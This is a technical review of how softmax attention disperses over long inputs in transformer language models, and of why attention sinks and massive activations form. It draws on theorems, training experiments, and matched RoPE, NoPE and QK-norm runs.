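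| Length in tokens | Weight, $D=10$ | Weight with a sink, $S=11$ | Gap needed for a weight of 0.73, no sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.734 | 0.245 | 10.0 |
| 128,000 | 0.147 | 0.105 | 12.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 14.8 |

The sink reduces the relevant token's weight most when the input is short. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, that weight falls by a factor of 5 without the sink but only 2.3 with it. A head with a large sink can look more stable as inputs grow simply because the sink had already lowered the relevant token's weight on short inputs. At a million tokens, the distractors outweigh the sink, and it makes hardly any difference to the relevant token's weight.

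### Bounded logits and dispersion

Dilution doesn't require equal distractors. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove it for any logits that stay between two fixed limits, $m$ and $M$, however long the input. The numerator of a weight is then at most $e^M$, and the denominator is at least $n$ times $e^m$, so

$$a_i\le\frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}}=\frac{e^{\delta}}{n},\qquad \delta=M-m$$

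Swapping the limits gives a minimum of $e^{-\delta}/n$. Every weight, including the sink's, therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

Their second theorem explains why a transformer's logits have such limits. A vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite set. Feedforward layers are continuous functions, so they map a closed, bounded set of vectors to a bounded set. Attention layers output weighted averages of value vectors, and these averages can't lie outside the range of the value vectors. Queries and keys in every layer therefore stay within limits that don't depend on $n$, and so do their dot products. If the model's parameters stay fixed and its heads attend to the whole input, every attention weight will fall below any given positive threshold once the input is long enough.

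However, the input may have to be very long before the cap stops a head from focusing on one token. Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Google's open models Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B and measured $\delta$ in every head. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. A spread of 5.7 caps every weight at about $300/n$, or 0.075 at 4,000 tokens, so a typical head was already unable to focus on one token. But the largest spreads were 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger, and for those heads the cap drops below 1 only beyond about 2.6 million and more than 100 trillion tokens, respectively. Since retrieval depends on a small minority of heads, the sharpest heads are probably a better guide than the average. Even so, $\delta$ overstates how well a head separates evidence from filler, because the highest logit may belong to the sink and the lowest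 to an unusual token.

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a transformer must recognise whether a string of bits starts with 1. If the first symbol's logit exceeds the others by a fixed amount, that symbol gets less attention weight as the string gets longer, so the model's answer becomes less certain.

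*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* defines dispersion for the whole distribution. A function that turns logits into weights disperses completely if, for every bounded sequence of logits,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{H}{\log n}=1$$

where $H$ is the attention entropy. Softmax meets this definition, and the cap on the weights shows why. If no weight exceeds $e^\delta/n$, then $-\log a_i$ is at least $\log n-\delta$ for every token. Entropy is the weighted average of these terms, so $H/\log n$ is at least $1-\delta/\log n$, which tends to 1. This minimum rises slowly. With a spread of 5.7, it is 0.52 at 128,000 tokens and 0.59 at one million. Actual entropy can rise much faster. For the head with $D=10$ and no sink, $H/\log n$ goes from 0.33 at 8,000 tokens to 0.89 at 128,000 and 0.99 at one million.

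These results apply to a single token or a fixed number of tokens. If a tenth of a document is relevant to a question, however long the document is, the total attention on that tenth need not fall. Dispersion is therefore a much bigger problem for retrieving one sentence than for judging a document's general subject.

### A few close competitors

When $D=10$, a distractor with the same logit as the relevant token takes as much weight as 22,026 ordinary tokens. At 8,000 tokens, one such distractor lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.73 to 0.42. Adding only ordinary tokens would lower it that far once the input was almost four times as long. Yinuo Liu makes this argument from the softmax formula and then tests it on measured attention.

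Longer inputs also make it more likely that some distractor scores highly by chance. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) model this by drawing the logits of $N$ distractors independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. They assume that the evidence has a logit of at most $\gamma$, and that whenever its attention weight is below some threshold $\rho$, the model answers correctly with probability at most $a_0$, which could be the success rate of guessing.

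The proof needs only one strong distractor. If any distractor's logit exceeds

$$b=\gamma+\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

then that distractor alone pushes the evidence below $\rho$. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below $x$. The probability that all $N$ distractors stay below $b$ is $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$, so the model's accuracy $A_N$ satisfies

$$A_N\le a_0+(1-a_0)\,\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$$

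If $\sigma=1$, $\gamma=4$ and $\rho=0.5$, then $b=4$, and each distractor has about one chance in 31,600 of exceeding $b$. The probability that none does is 0.78 with 8,000 distractors and 0.02 with 128,000. The highest of $N$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, and the evidence's logit has to grow at least that fast to keep the bound from falling.

This requirement seems lighter than the $\log n$ of the basic derivation because the theorem considers only the highest distractor. Ghaffari and colleagues note that all the other distractors combined can also outweigh the evidence. With $\sigma=1$, the exponentials of 128,000 distractors add up to about $128{,}000\times e^{1/2}$, or 211,000. The evidence then needs a logit of about 12.3 to get half the attention, while $\sqrt{2\log N}$ is only 4.9. Their margin is therefore necessary but far from sufficient in this case. The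 few highest distractors outweigh the rest only when the head's logits vary more, with $\sigma$ larger than about $\sqrt{2\log N}$.

To check the assumptions, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences and recorded the attention each sentence received in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They scored each sentence by the standardised logarithm of its attention mass. The scores weren't normally distributed, and with 100 sentences they weren't independent either. Still, the average maximum score in the Llama model was 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 for 20, 50 and 100 sentences, close to the 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04 that $\sqrt{2\log N}$ gives. In Gemma, it was 4.18 at 50 sentences, well above the formula's 2.80.

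The match in Llama is weaker evidence than it appears, because $\sqrt{2\log N}$ is an approximation for very large $N$. The average maximum of 20, 50 or 100 standard normal draws is 1.87, 2.25 or 2.51. Llama's maxima are higher in all three cases, as we'd expect if very high scores are more common than in a normal distribution. A range of 20 to 100 sentences is also too narrow to establish how the maximum grows over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

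Ghaffari and colleagues more usefully distinguish an input's length from its effective distractor count, the number of distractors with a real chance of scoring near the evidence. A near-copy of the evidence adds one to this count, while thousands of filler tokens might add nothing. They did not measure the count directly, so it can't yet predict when a particular model will fail.

### Multiplying logits by a factor that grows with length

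Since the gap has to grow with $\log n$, the obvious remedy is to multiply every logit by $\log n$. Chiang and Cholak proposed this for their bit-string problem. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, applied it to language models and reported better retrieval from long inputs. If $z_i$ is the original logit and $s$ a constant, the weights become

$$a_i=\frac{e^{(s\log n)z_i}}{\sum_j e^{(s\log n)z_j}}=\frac{n^{s z_i}}{\sum_j n^{s z_j}}$$

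A relevant token whose original logit is $\Delta$ above equal distractors gets a weight of

$$a=\frac{n^{s\Delta}}{n^{s\Delta}+n-1}$$

As the input grows, the relevant token's weight rises towards 1 if $s\Delta$ is above 1. If $s\Delta$ is below 1, the weight still falls towards zero, though more slowly than without scaling. At exactly 1, the weight is $n/(2n-1)$, just over a half at every length. If $s$ is set so that the earlier head's scaled gap is 10 at 8,000 tokens, $s\Delta$ is about 1.11, and the weight rises from 0.73 at that length to 0.79 at 128,000 tokens and 0.83 at one million.

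However, scaling magnifies every difference between logits, including those that favour the wrong token. With the sink included, the relevant token's weight at a million tokens is 0.17, which is much higher than 0.02 but still lower than the 0.245 it had at 8,000, because the sink's lead over it has also grown. A distractor that outscores the relevant token would extend its lead in the same way. Veličković and colleagues give this as a reason not to make attention as sharp as possible, which would put all the weight on the highest logit even when it belongs to the wrong token.

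Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive the same threshold from the way that tokens affect each other. In their simplest model, a token's score with itself is 1 and its score with every other token is $\rho$, a constant between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the threshold above). The gap is $1-\rho$, so the critical value is

$$s=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

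When $s$ is below its critical value, each token averages over all the others, and without the connections that carry a token's old representation past the attention layer, all tokens converge on the same vector. When $s$ is above the critical value, each token attends only to itself and receives no information from its context. For $\rho=0.5$, the critical value is 2. After one attention layer, the cosine similarity between two tokens then tends to 1 if $s<2$, 0.8 if $s=2$ and 0.5 if $s>2$. If the similarities vary between two limits instead of being equal, the threshold becomes a range, but the multiplier still has to grow with $\log n$.

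Other assumptions about the scores give other growth rates. If they are random normal draws, a multiplier of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ is enough for the few highest to take a substantial share, for the reason given above for large $\sigma$. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, instead fix a query and scatter the keys at random over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. With a multiplier $\beta$, softmax hardly distinguishes keys whose scores differ by less than $1/\beta$. The keys that come this close to a perfect match lie in a small patch around the query, with a radius proportional to $\beta^{-1/2}$. The surface of the sphere has $d-1$ dimensions, so the expected number of keys in the patch is proportional to $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$. Keeping that number constant requires

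$$\beta\propto n^{2/(d-1)}$$

With a smaller multiplier, ever more keys share the attention, and with a larger one, the nearest key takes all of it.

| Assumption about the scores | Growth of the multiplier | Increase from 8,000 to 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One token a fixed gap above equal distractors | $\log n$ | 1.54 times |
| Independent normal scores | $\sqrt{\log n}$ | 1.24 times |
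| Random keys on a sphere, $d=128$ | $n^{2/127}$ | 1.08 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, $d=5$ | $n^{1/2}$ | 11.2 times |

Bruno and colleagues attribute these differences to the geometry of the competing scores and see no contradiction between the results. The models also differ in what they are meant to preserve. Only the first designates a relevant token. In the others, the highest-scoring tokens count as the ones worth attending to, so the right multiplier keeps attention selective but doesn't ensure that it selects the evidence. The correct multiplier must also be found partly by measurement, because the number of coordinates in a head is not a reliable guide to $d$. Keys that occupy a surface of fewer dimensions behave as if $d$ were smaller.

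### Giving distractors exactly zero weight

Softmax gives every token some weight because an exponential is never zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces it with $\alpha$-entmax, an existing function that can return exact zeros:

$$a_i=\big[(\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets with the plus sign turn negative numbers into zero, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. At $\alpha=2$, each weight is the part of its logit above $\tau$.

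When $\alpha=2$, a relevant token has a logit of 10 and any number of distractors have logits of 0, the threshold is 9, so the relevant token gets a weight of 1 and the distractors get 0. Adding a token with a logit of 9.6 would raise the threshold to 9.3 and split the attention 0.7 to 0.3, but one with a logit of 8.9 would get no weight. In general, the top token gets all the weight once its logit exceeds the next highest by at least $1/(\alpha-1)$, which is 1 for $\alpha=2$ and 2 for $\alpha=1.5$. This gap doesn't depend on $n$. Adding a token below the threshold changes no other weight, whereas under softmax every added token lowers all the other weights.

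$\alpha$-entmax still spreads attention over distractors if many of them have logits close to the highest. If the number of tokens with nonzero weight grows no faster than $n^c$ for some $c < 1$, the limit of $H/\log n$ is at most $c$, but $\alpha$-entmax does not guarantee such slow growth.

$\alpha$-entmax can also discard too many tokens. The range between the highest and lowest of $n$ normal draws grows as about $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so with a fixed $\alpha$ the weights may become too concentrated on long inputs. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* therefore multiplies the logits by $\delta+\beta(\log n)^{\gamma}$. In this formula, $\delta$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are adjustable numbers that differ between heads. A positive $\gamma$ sharpens attention as inputs grow, as scalable softmax does, while a negative $\gamma$ softens it. With $\delta=0$ and $\gamma=-0.5$, the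 multiplier cancels the $\sqrt{\log n}$ growth in the range of normal scores.

*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) combines the two functions. It applies $\alpha$-entmax to summaries of chunks of text, which removes some chunks entirely, and then applies softmax to the tokens in the remaining chunks. If a chunk contains the evidence but has a poor summary, the first step can remove it, and no later sharpening within that layer would recover it.

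### Learned logits and position

The theorems hold for a model with fixed parameters, but training can change the gap. To keep the weight at 0.73 as the input grows from 8,000 tokens to one million, the logit gap needs to grow by only 4.8, and some Gemma heads already had spreads much larger than 14.8. Even with fixed parameters, a head's gap could keep growing with input length and reach its limit only beyond the lengths people actually use. Veličković and colleagues show that this limit depends on the lengths of the vectors entering the head and on how far its query and key matrices can stretch them. A head therefore needs large parameters or long vectors to be sharp, and we can't tell from softmax alone whether training will produce them.

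Position encoding doesn't appear in the basic derivation. RoPE rotates queries and keys without changing their lengths, so their dot products stay within the same bounds as without rotation. Attention must therefore disperse when logits are bounded, in RoPE and NoPE models alike. In the random-key model, Bruno and colleagues find that RoPE changes only a constant and not the exponent $2/(d-1)$. ALiBi's penalty, however, grows without limit as distance increases. The exponentials of distant tokens then shrink so fast that their sum stays finite, so recent tokens can keep their weight in an input of any length, while distant evidence loses weight even faster than under dilution.

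Dilution can also occur when positions stay within the range covered in training. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small model to pick the relevant document from a large collection. They restarted the RoPE positions at each document, so adding documents never created a larger distance. The correct document's share of one layer's attention output still fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Unfamiliar RoPE angles can't explain this fall, but the number of documents may not be the only cause, because many of the added documents closely resembled the correct one.

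In an ordinary long document, RoPE can change the gap between the evidence's logit and those of other tokens, because greater distance may raise or lower the evidence's logit. In a NoPE model, added text can change that logit only by changing the query and key vectors. If a RoPE model and a NoPE model had identical logits, softmax would dilute the evidence equally in both, so any difference in dilution must come from their logits.

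## Training experiments: why the sink forms and how it depends on length

An untrained model has no attention sink. The first token's high logit is learned, so researchers have looked for the cause by changing one part of training at a time. In the largest set of such experiments, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with RoPE and about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, in inputs of 2,048 tokens. They measured the sink rate, the percentage of heads above their 0.3 threshold, on inputs of 64 tokens.

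In the standard model, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and the final sink rate was 18%. A lower learning rate delayed the sink and left it weaker, even with extra steps to compensate. Training on a much smaller set of text for the same number of steps made the sink disappear. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, raised the sink rate from 15% with no penalty to 41% at a strength of 0.5. At a strength of 5 the sink was gone, but the model also predicted text badly.

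In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found much the same in models with 7 billion parameters. Their sink rate, which counts a sink on any token in the first half of a 64-token input, was 46% after 100 billion training tokens and 63% after 200 billion. It fell when the learning rate was far too low or somewhat too high. Models that train well therefore usually have a strong sink.

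### The softmax constraint

To test Xiao and colleagues' idea that softmax forces heads to put their weight somewhere, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately and lets all the weights be small at once. The sink rate fell from 18% to 0.4%. When they divided the sigmoid scores by their sum, so that the weights again added up to one, the rate rose to 30%. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sink rate was 45% with softmax and 2.5% with sigmoid, at nearly the same validation loss (3.07 and 3.10).

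They also gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads and left the first token entirely. An extra value vector without a key made almost no difference. But when they replaced the zero vector with fixed vectors of increasing norm, the sink moved back to the first token. Heads evidently need a key that attracts weight and a value that adds almost nothing to the output, and the first token supplies both if there is no better option.

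### Sinks under different position encodings

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists RoPE among the structural biases that favour sinks. Gu and colleagues trained models that differed only in which of six encodings they used, and a sink formed in all of them.

| Position encoding | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Fixed sine and cosine vectors | 32.7% | 3.74 |
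| Learned position vectors | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| Learned bias for each distance | 35.5% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.2% | 3.73 |

RoPE is therefore not necessary for a sink. The ranking of the encodings is much less certain, because the table has one figure for each and repeated runs can differ widely. The difference between RoPE and NoPE is only two percentage points, and it applies only to 64-token inputs.

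### A position or a token

All six models have a causal mask, so the first token receives only its own value vector, while every later token receives an average of several. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimate the effect by giving every value vector a length of 1 and every pair of them an average dot product of $c$. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

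$$c+(1-c)\sum_i a_i^2$$

For the first token, the sum and the length of the output are both 1. For a token that attends evenly to 100 tokens, the sum is 0.01, and the output's length is about 0.55 when $c=0.3$. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the 65th. Later parts of the model can use this difference to recognise the first token, whatever word it is.

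Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested the explanation on Llama-2-7B. When they blocked only the eleventh token from attending to earlier tokens, it became a sink. It also became one when they increased the difference between its attention output and the average output. Lengthening the output vector alone did not have this effect, so the sink depends on how far the output differs from the average.

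Text made of one repeated token provides another check. Gu and colleagues prove that under RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE, all tokens in such text have identical representations, because an average of identical vectors is the same vector. The first token therefore no longer stands out, which explains why Llama and Mistral lose their sinks. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, so its first token remains distinct, and 62% of heads in its largest version keep their sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces the sink in all architectures.

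A model can also learn to use a particular token as its sink. When Gu and colleagues placed the same token second or third in every training input, that token became the sink. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted a fixed mask token at different positions during training. At position 2 the mask token replaced the first token as the sink, but when it was placed at about position 16 or later, the first token remained the sink. A likely reason is that the tokens before a late mask token can't attend to it and still need a sink.

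Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, argue that the sink attaches to a token. Llama and Mistral normally start every input with a special marker. When they moved this marker to position 8, counting from zero, the strongest head gave it an average weight of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. In Llama, the strongest weight on position 0 was still 0.59. Replacing the marker at position 0 with an uncommon word brought that weight below 0.05.

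This last result appears to conflict with that of Runyu Peng and colleagues, who removed the marker from the same Llama model and saw the sink rate fall only from 90% to 79%. Their figures for different starting layers imply that the entire loss was in the first two layers, where no head had a sink without the marker. The two studies would agree if Ruscio and colleagues measured an early layer. The Mistral figures from Ruscio and colleagues suggest something similar, because the strongest head gave the marker in its usual place only 0.27 of its attention, while Runyu Peng and colleagues found 87% of Mistral's heads above 0.3. If so, the evidence that the sink follows the marker is strong only for the early layers of Llama.

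In Mistral, removing the marker cut the sink rate from 87% to 2%. Runyu Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention: the marker soon falls outside the window, so the model never learns to use the first position itself. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report a training experiment in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that points to a different cause. They trained models of about 120 million parameters, without sliding windows, on 30 billion tokens and varied how the training text began.

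| Start of the training inputs | Sink rate with marker | Sink rate without marker | Loss without marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker always first | 90.8% | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Marker before each document, attention within documents only | 83.3% | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| No start marker, only a marker after each document | 65.1% | 65.2% | 2.70 |

With the marker in place, all three had a loss of 2.67 to 2.69. (In the last row, the marker is the one that normally ends a document.) A model trained only on inputs that start with the same marker comes to depend on it. If training inputs sometimes start with ordinary text, the model also learns to use whatever comes first. This could explain the contrast between Mistral and Llama without involving sliding windows, but only if their developers prepared the training text in these different ways.

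The sink seems to form on an early token that the model can identify reliably. The causal mask lets the model identify the first token in every input, and a fixed marker is even easier to identify when training always includes one.

### Massive activations

Once a model has detected its sink token, it usually gives that token massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates of the token's representation that exceed normal values by several orders of magnitude. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues studied, one or two early layers add these values, which then persist because each layer adds its output to the existing representation. Layers near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes massive activations appearing abruptly within one layer.

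The large values come mainly from the feedforward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For most tokens, its output in these coordinates is small. But when the input aligns with one particular direction, the output grows with the square of that alignment. Sun and colleagues placed every token in each model's vocabulary at the start of an input, and more than 98% of them produced the large values. Most of the exceptions were characters that rarely appeared in training.

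These values help form a sink because of normalisation. Before each attention layer, most current models rescale each token's representation to a standard length. Suppose a representation has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. Rescaling turns these into about 63.9 and 0.064. The word's own content almost vanishes, leaving nearly the same vector in every input. Heads can therefore learn queries that match this token's key. The key is a short vector, and the match depends on its angle. Wider heads have more dimensions in which to separate this key from the others. When Sun and colleagues raised the number of coordinates per head from 8 to 128, the sink rate rose from 4% to 46%.

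Models often form attention sinks through massive activations, but they can also form sinks without them. Sun and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-parameter model from scratch after each change to its normalisation.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
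| After each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Separate squashing of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The largest activation fell by as much as 98%, while the sink rate barely changed or rose. With ordinary normalisation but no weight decay, the largest activation tripled to 12,275 and the sink rate fell to 34%. Gu and colleagues had already found a similar separation in models with an extra key and a zero value, which had strong sinks on that key but no massive activations. The size of the largest activations therefore can't be used to measure the sink.

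### Over-mixing and training length

Barbero and colleagues ask what a model gains from a sink. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers of mixing, the tokens' representations can become too similar to be useful. They propose that sinks slow this process. To measure mixing, they ask how much a small change in the initial representation of token $i$ can alter the final representation of token $j$. In outline, their bound for a model with $L$ layers is

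$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^{L}\sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}}A^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots A^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,A^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Here $x_i^{(0)}$ is the initial representation of token $i$, and $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change. $A^{(\ell)}_{k,i}$ is the total weight that the heads of layer $\ell$ give to token $i$ when processing token $k$. It includes an extra 1 when $k=i$, because each token keeps its old representation. The sum covers every path the change could take from token $i$ to token $j$. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the change doesn't affect the attention weights.

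The first token can't attend to later tokens, so changes in them never affect it, and attention on it adds nothing to this sum. If every head raises its attention on the first token from zero to 0.8 and shrinks its other weights in proportion, a step from one later token to another has a fifth of its former weight. A route with three such steps has 1/125 of its former weight.

Greater depth adds steps to every route, so the bound gives a clear reason for deeper models to need stronger sinks. The argument is weaker for length, because each head's weights sum to one and the bounds for all input tokens therefore add up to $(C(H+1))^L$ in a model with $H$ heads per layer, however long the input. The prediction that longer contexts need stronger sinks depends instead on the dispersion that Veličković and colleagues proved, which adds to the mixing as the input grows.

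To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a short text about Shakespeare and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker, which also removed the sink. However, removing the marker can damage a model in other ways, as in their training experiment, where the loss was 7.56, and that damage may explain some of the extra spread.

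In Llama 3.1, the share of heads with an average attention weight above 0.8 on the marker was 46% in the model with 32 layers, 73% in the one with 80 and 78% in the one with 126. This fits the prediction that the share rises with depth, but the larger models also have wider layers and more heads.

To test the effect of length, one study trained models of about 120 million parameters on inputs of 128 to 2,048 tokens, using 5 billion training tokens for each model. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at the longer lengths, although all the models had similar validation losses. This is the best evidence that longer training inputs strengthen the sink, but it comes from small models with little training.

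### Which positions enter the loss

Sun and colleagues varied training length differently, by choosing which positions in each input counted towards the training loss, and so which predictions the model learned to improve.

| Positions in the loss | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
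| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When the loss started at the first position, Sun and colleagues found that a sixteen-fold increase in maximum length hardly changed the sink rate. This disagrees with the results of Barbero and colleagues over the range both studies covered, 256 to 2,048 tokens. But the models of Sun and colleagues had about 60 times as many parameters and 20 times as much training text. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks generally developed faster at longer lengths until the effect levelled off, and they expected further training to sharpen them. Longer inputs may therefore make sinks form sooner without making them much more common in the end. Training Barbero and colleagues' smaller models for longer at each length would test this.

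The collapse in the other four rows doesn't contradict Barbero and colleagues, because all of Barbero's models were also trained to predict from early positions. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when it predicts from nearby words, and that a model trained only at long range doesn't need this. However, they measured every sink rate on 64-token inputs, while the loss in these runs started at position 1,024 or later, so they only measured attention from positions where the models had never been trained to predict. A model could show no sink in attention from position 50 and a large one in attention from position 3,000. This is more plausible because all four runs still produced massive activations on some tokens. Measuring attention from positions included in the loss would show whether these models form sinks there.

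Rizwan and colleagues removed even more of the loss by computing it only on the answer at the end. They compared this with computing it at every position, training their one-million-parameter softmax model on the same retrieval task in both cases.

| Positions in the loss | Sink mass | Sink mass in each run | Highest layer | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 0.316 | 0.455, 0.089, 0.405 | 0.633 | 32.0% |
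| Answer only | 0.049 | 0.051, 0.046, 0.050 | 0.067 | 33.3% |

The answer-only models were close to the even share of 0.044, so they had practically no sink. All three runs with a full loss were above all three answer-only runs. If the loss made no difference, this ordering would occur by chance one time in twenty.

Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective creates the sink, because both versions had the same architecture. This is convincing for this model, but the softmax experiments of Gu and colleagues show that architecture also matters. The measurement has the same limitation as in Sun and colleagues' work, since sink mass is averaged over all positions and the answer-only models had learned to predict from just one. Together, the two experiments suggest that a sink forms at the positions from which a model must predict, which would also explain why it disappears when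 most of those positions are excluded from the loss.

The similar recall scores, 32% and 33%, are weaker evidence because a model that returned any value from the input, without using the question, would score 25%. Neither version retrieved much, so we can't tell whether a sink would help or harm a model that retrieves well.

If heads use the sink when they have nothing relevant to read, less predictable text should strengthen it. Rizwan and colleagues saw sink mass rise from 0.095 to 0.438 when they increased the random share of the filler from 15% to 50%. But they trained only one model at each setting, and both values fall within the range that three runs of the same model had produced.

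## Matched training runs: RoPE, NoPE and QK-norm

Most of these training experiments used small models or measured attention on 64-token inputs, so we can't learn much from them about how a large model divides its attention over a long document. Comparing released models doesn't help much either, because they differ in data, size and training schedule as well as in design. A few teams have therefore trained large models that differ only in one or two design choices.

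Yang and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, trained three models with 8 billion parameters each. One used RoPE, one used NoPE, and the third used RoPE with QK-norm, which rescales each query and key to a standard length before the head compares them. Developers add QK-norm to stop logits from growing out of control during training. The team trained each model on 750 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on inputs of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens in a ratio of three to one. For fine-tuning, they raised the RoPE base frequency from 10,000 to 2 million in the two RoPE models.

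| Model | Validation loss | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Needle score at 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 1.52 | 73.7 | 81.1 | 9.82 |
| RoPE with QK-norm | 1.53 | 73.7 | 80.5 | 7.93 |
| NoPE | 1.58 | 72.2 | 76.9 | 9.03 |

The needle score is out of 10 and covers evidence at many depths, with 16 trials at each depth. QK-norm hardly changed scores on the short tasks but gave the lowest needle score. NoPE did worse than RoPE on every short task, most clearly on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

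NoPE was also weaker on ordinary text in other matched runs. In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the share of each head's coordinates that RoPE rotates. Rotating a tenth of them was enough to match full RoPE, while NoPE ended with a higher loss. In two of the smaller set-ups, the NoPE model's loss rose sharply during training and never recovered, unless the model had QK-norm.

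*RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (Lévy, Videau and colleagues, 2026) compared the perplexity of 1-billion-parameter models over the second half of their 4,096-token training length. NoPE's perplexity was 21.0, about 20% higher than the 17.2 to 17.5 of the models trained with a position signal. Cohere's gap of 0.06 in validation loss corresponds to a perplexity difference of about 6%. Lévy and colleagues found that NoPE became more competitive as models grew, which could help explain Cohere's smaller gap, but Cohere's models also trained on different data and for longer.

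### Dilution and extrapolation in the RoPE model

Yang and colleagues placed the evidence about halfway through the input. They recorded the attention, averaged over all heads and layers, from the question and completion at the end to each of their four segments. They published the exact figures for the RoPE model.

| Segment | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten tokens | 0.386 | 0.354 | 0.346 |
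| Evidence | 0.0328 | 0.0201 | 0.0010 |
| Question and completion | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.178 |
| Everything else | 0.381 | 0.434 | 0.475 |

The sink barely changed as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The evidence lost about two fifths of its attention mass between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, which is less than dilution could have caused, and 95% of the remainder between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

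Dilution alone can't explain a twentyfold fall over that range. Suppose every token keeps its logit and the added filler has logits like those of the existing filler. Quadrupling the input length would then at most quadruple the sum of the exponentials in any head, so the evidence would keep at least a quarter of its attention mass. The rest of the fall, a factor of five or more, must come from changes in the logits.

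Extrapolation is an obvious possible cause, since 128,000 tokens is almost twice the longest input in fine-tuning. However, evidence in the middle of that input is about 64,000 tokens from the question, which is just within the fine-tuning length. Training included such distances, though rarely, because only the last 1,500 or so tokens of a 65,536-token input have anything that far behind them. The distances from the question to the first half of the 128,000-token input were new. The unfamiliar rotation angles at those distances could have raised the logits of irrelevant text, or disturbed early layers and so changed the queries and keys in later ones. The four masses don't distinguish between these possibilities.

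An average of 0.0010 across the model's 1,024 heads is equivalent to one head putting all its attention on the evidence, compared with about 34 heads at 8,000 tokens. The model still scored 7.40 on the needle test at 128,000 tokens, over all depths, so it often found the answer at a length where the average attention on the evidence was tiny.

### More attention on the evidence, but a lower score

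Yang and colleagues show the attention masses for the other two models only in a chart. At all three lengths, NoPE put the most attention on the evidence, RoPE came second and QK-norm third. But NoPE had a lower needle score than RoPE, 9.03 against 9.82, so attention on the evidence does not by itself determine retrieval.

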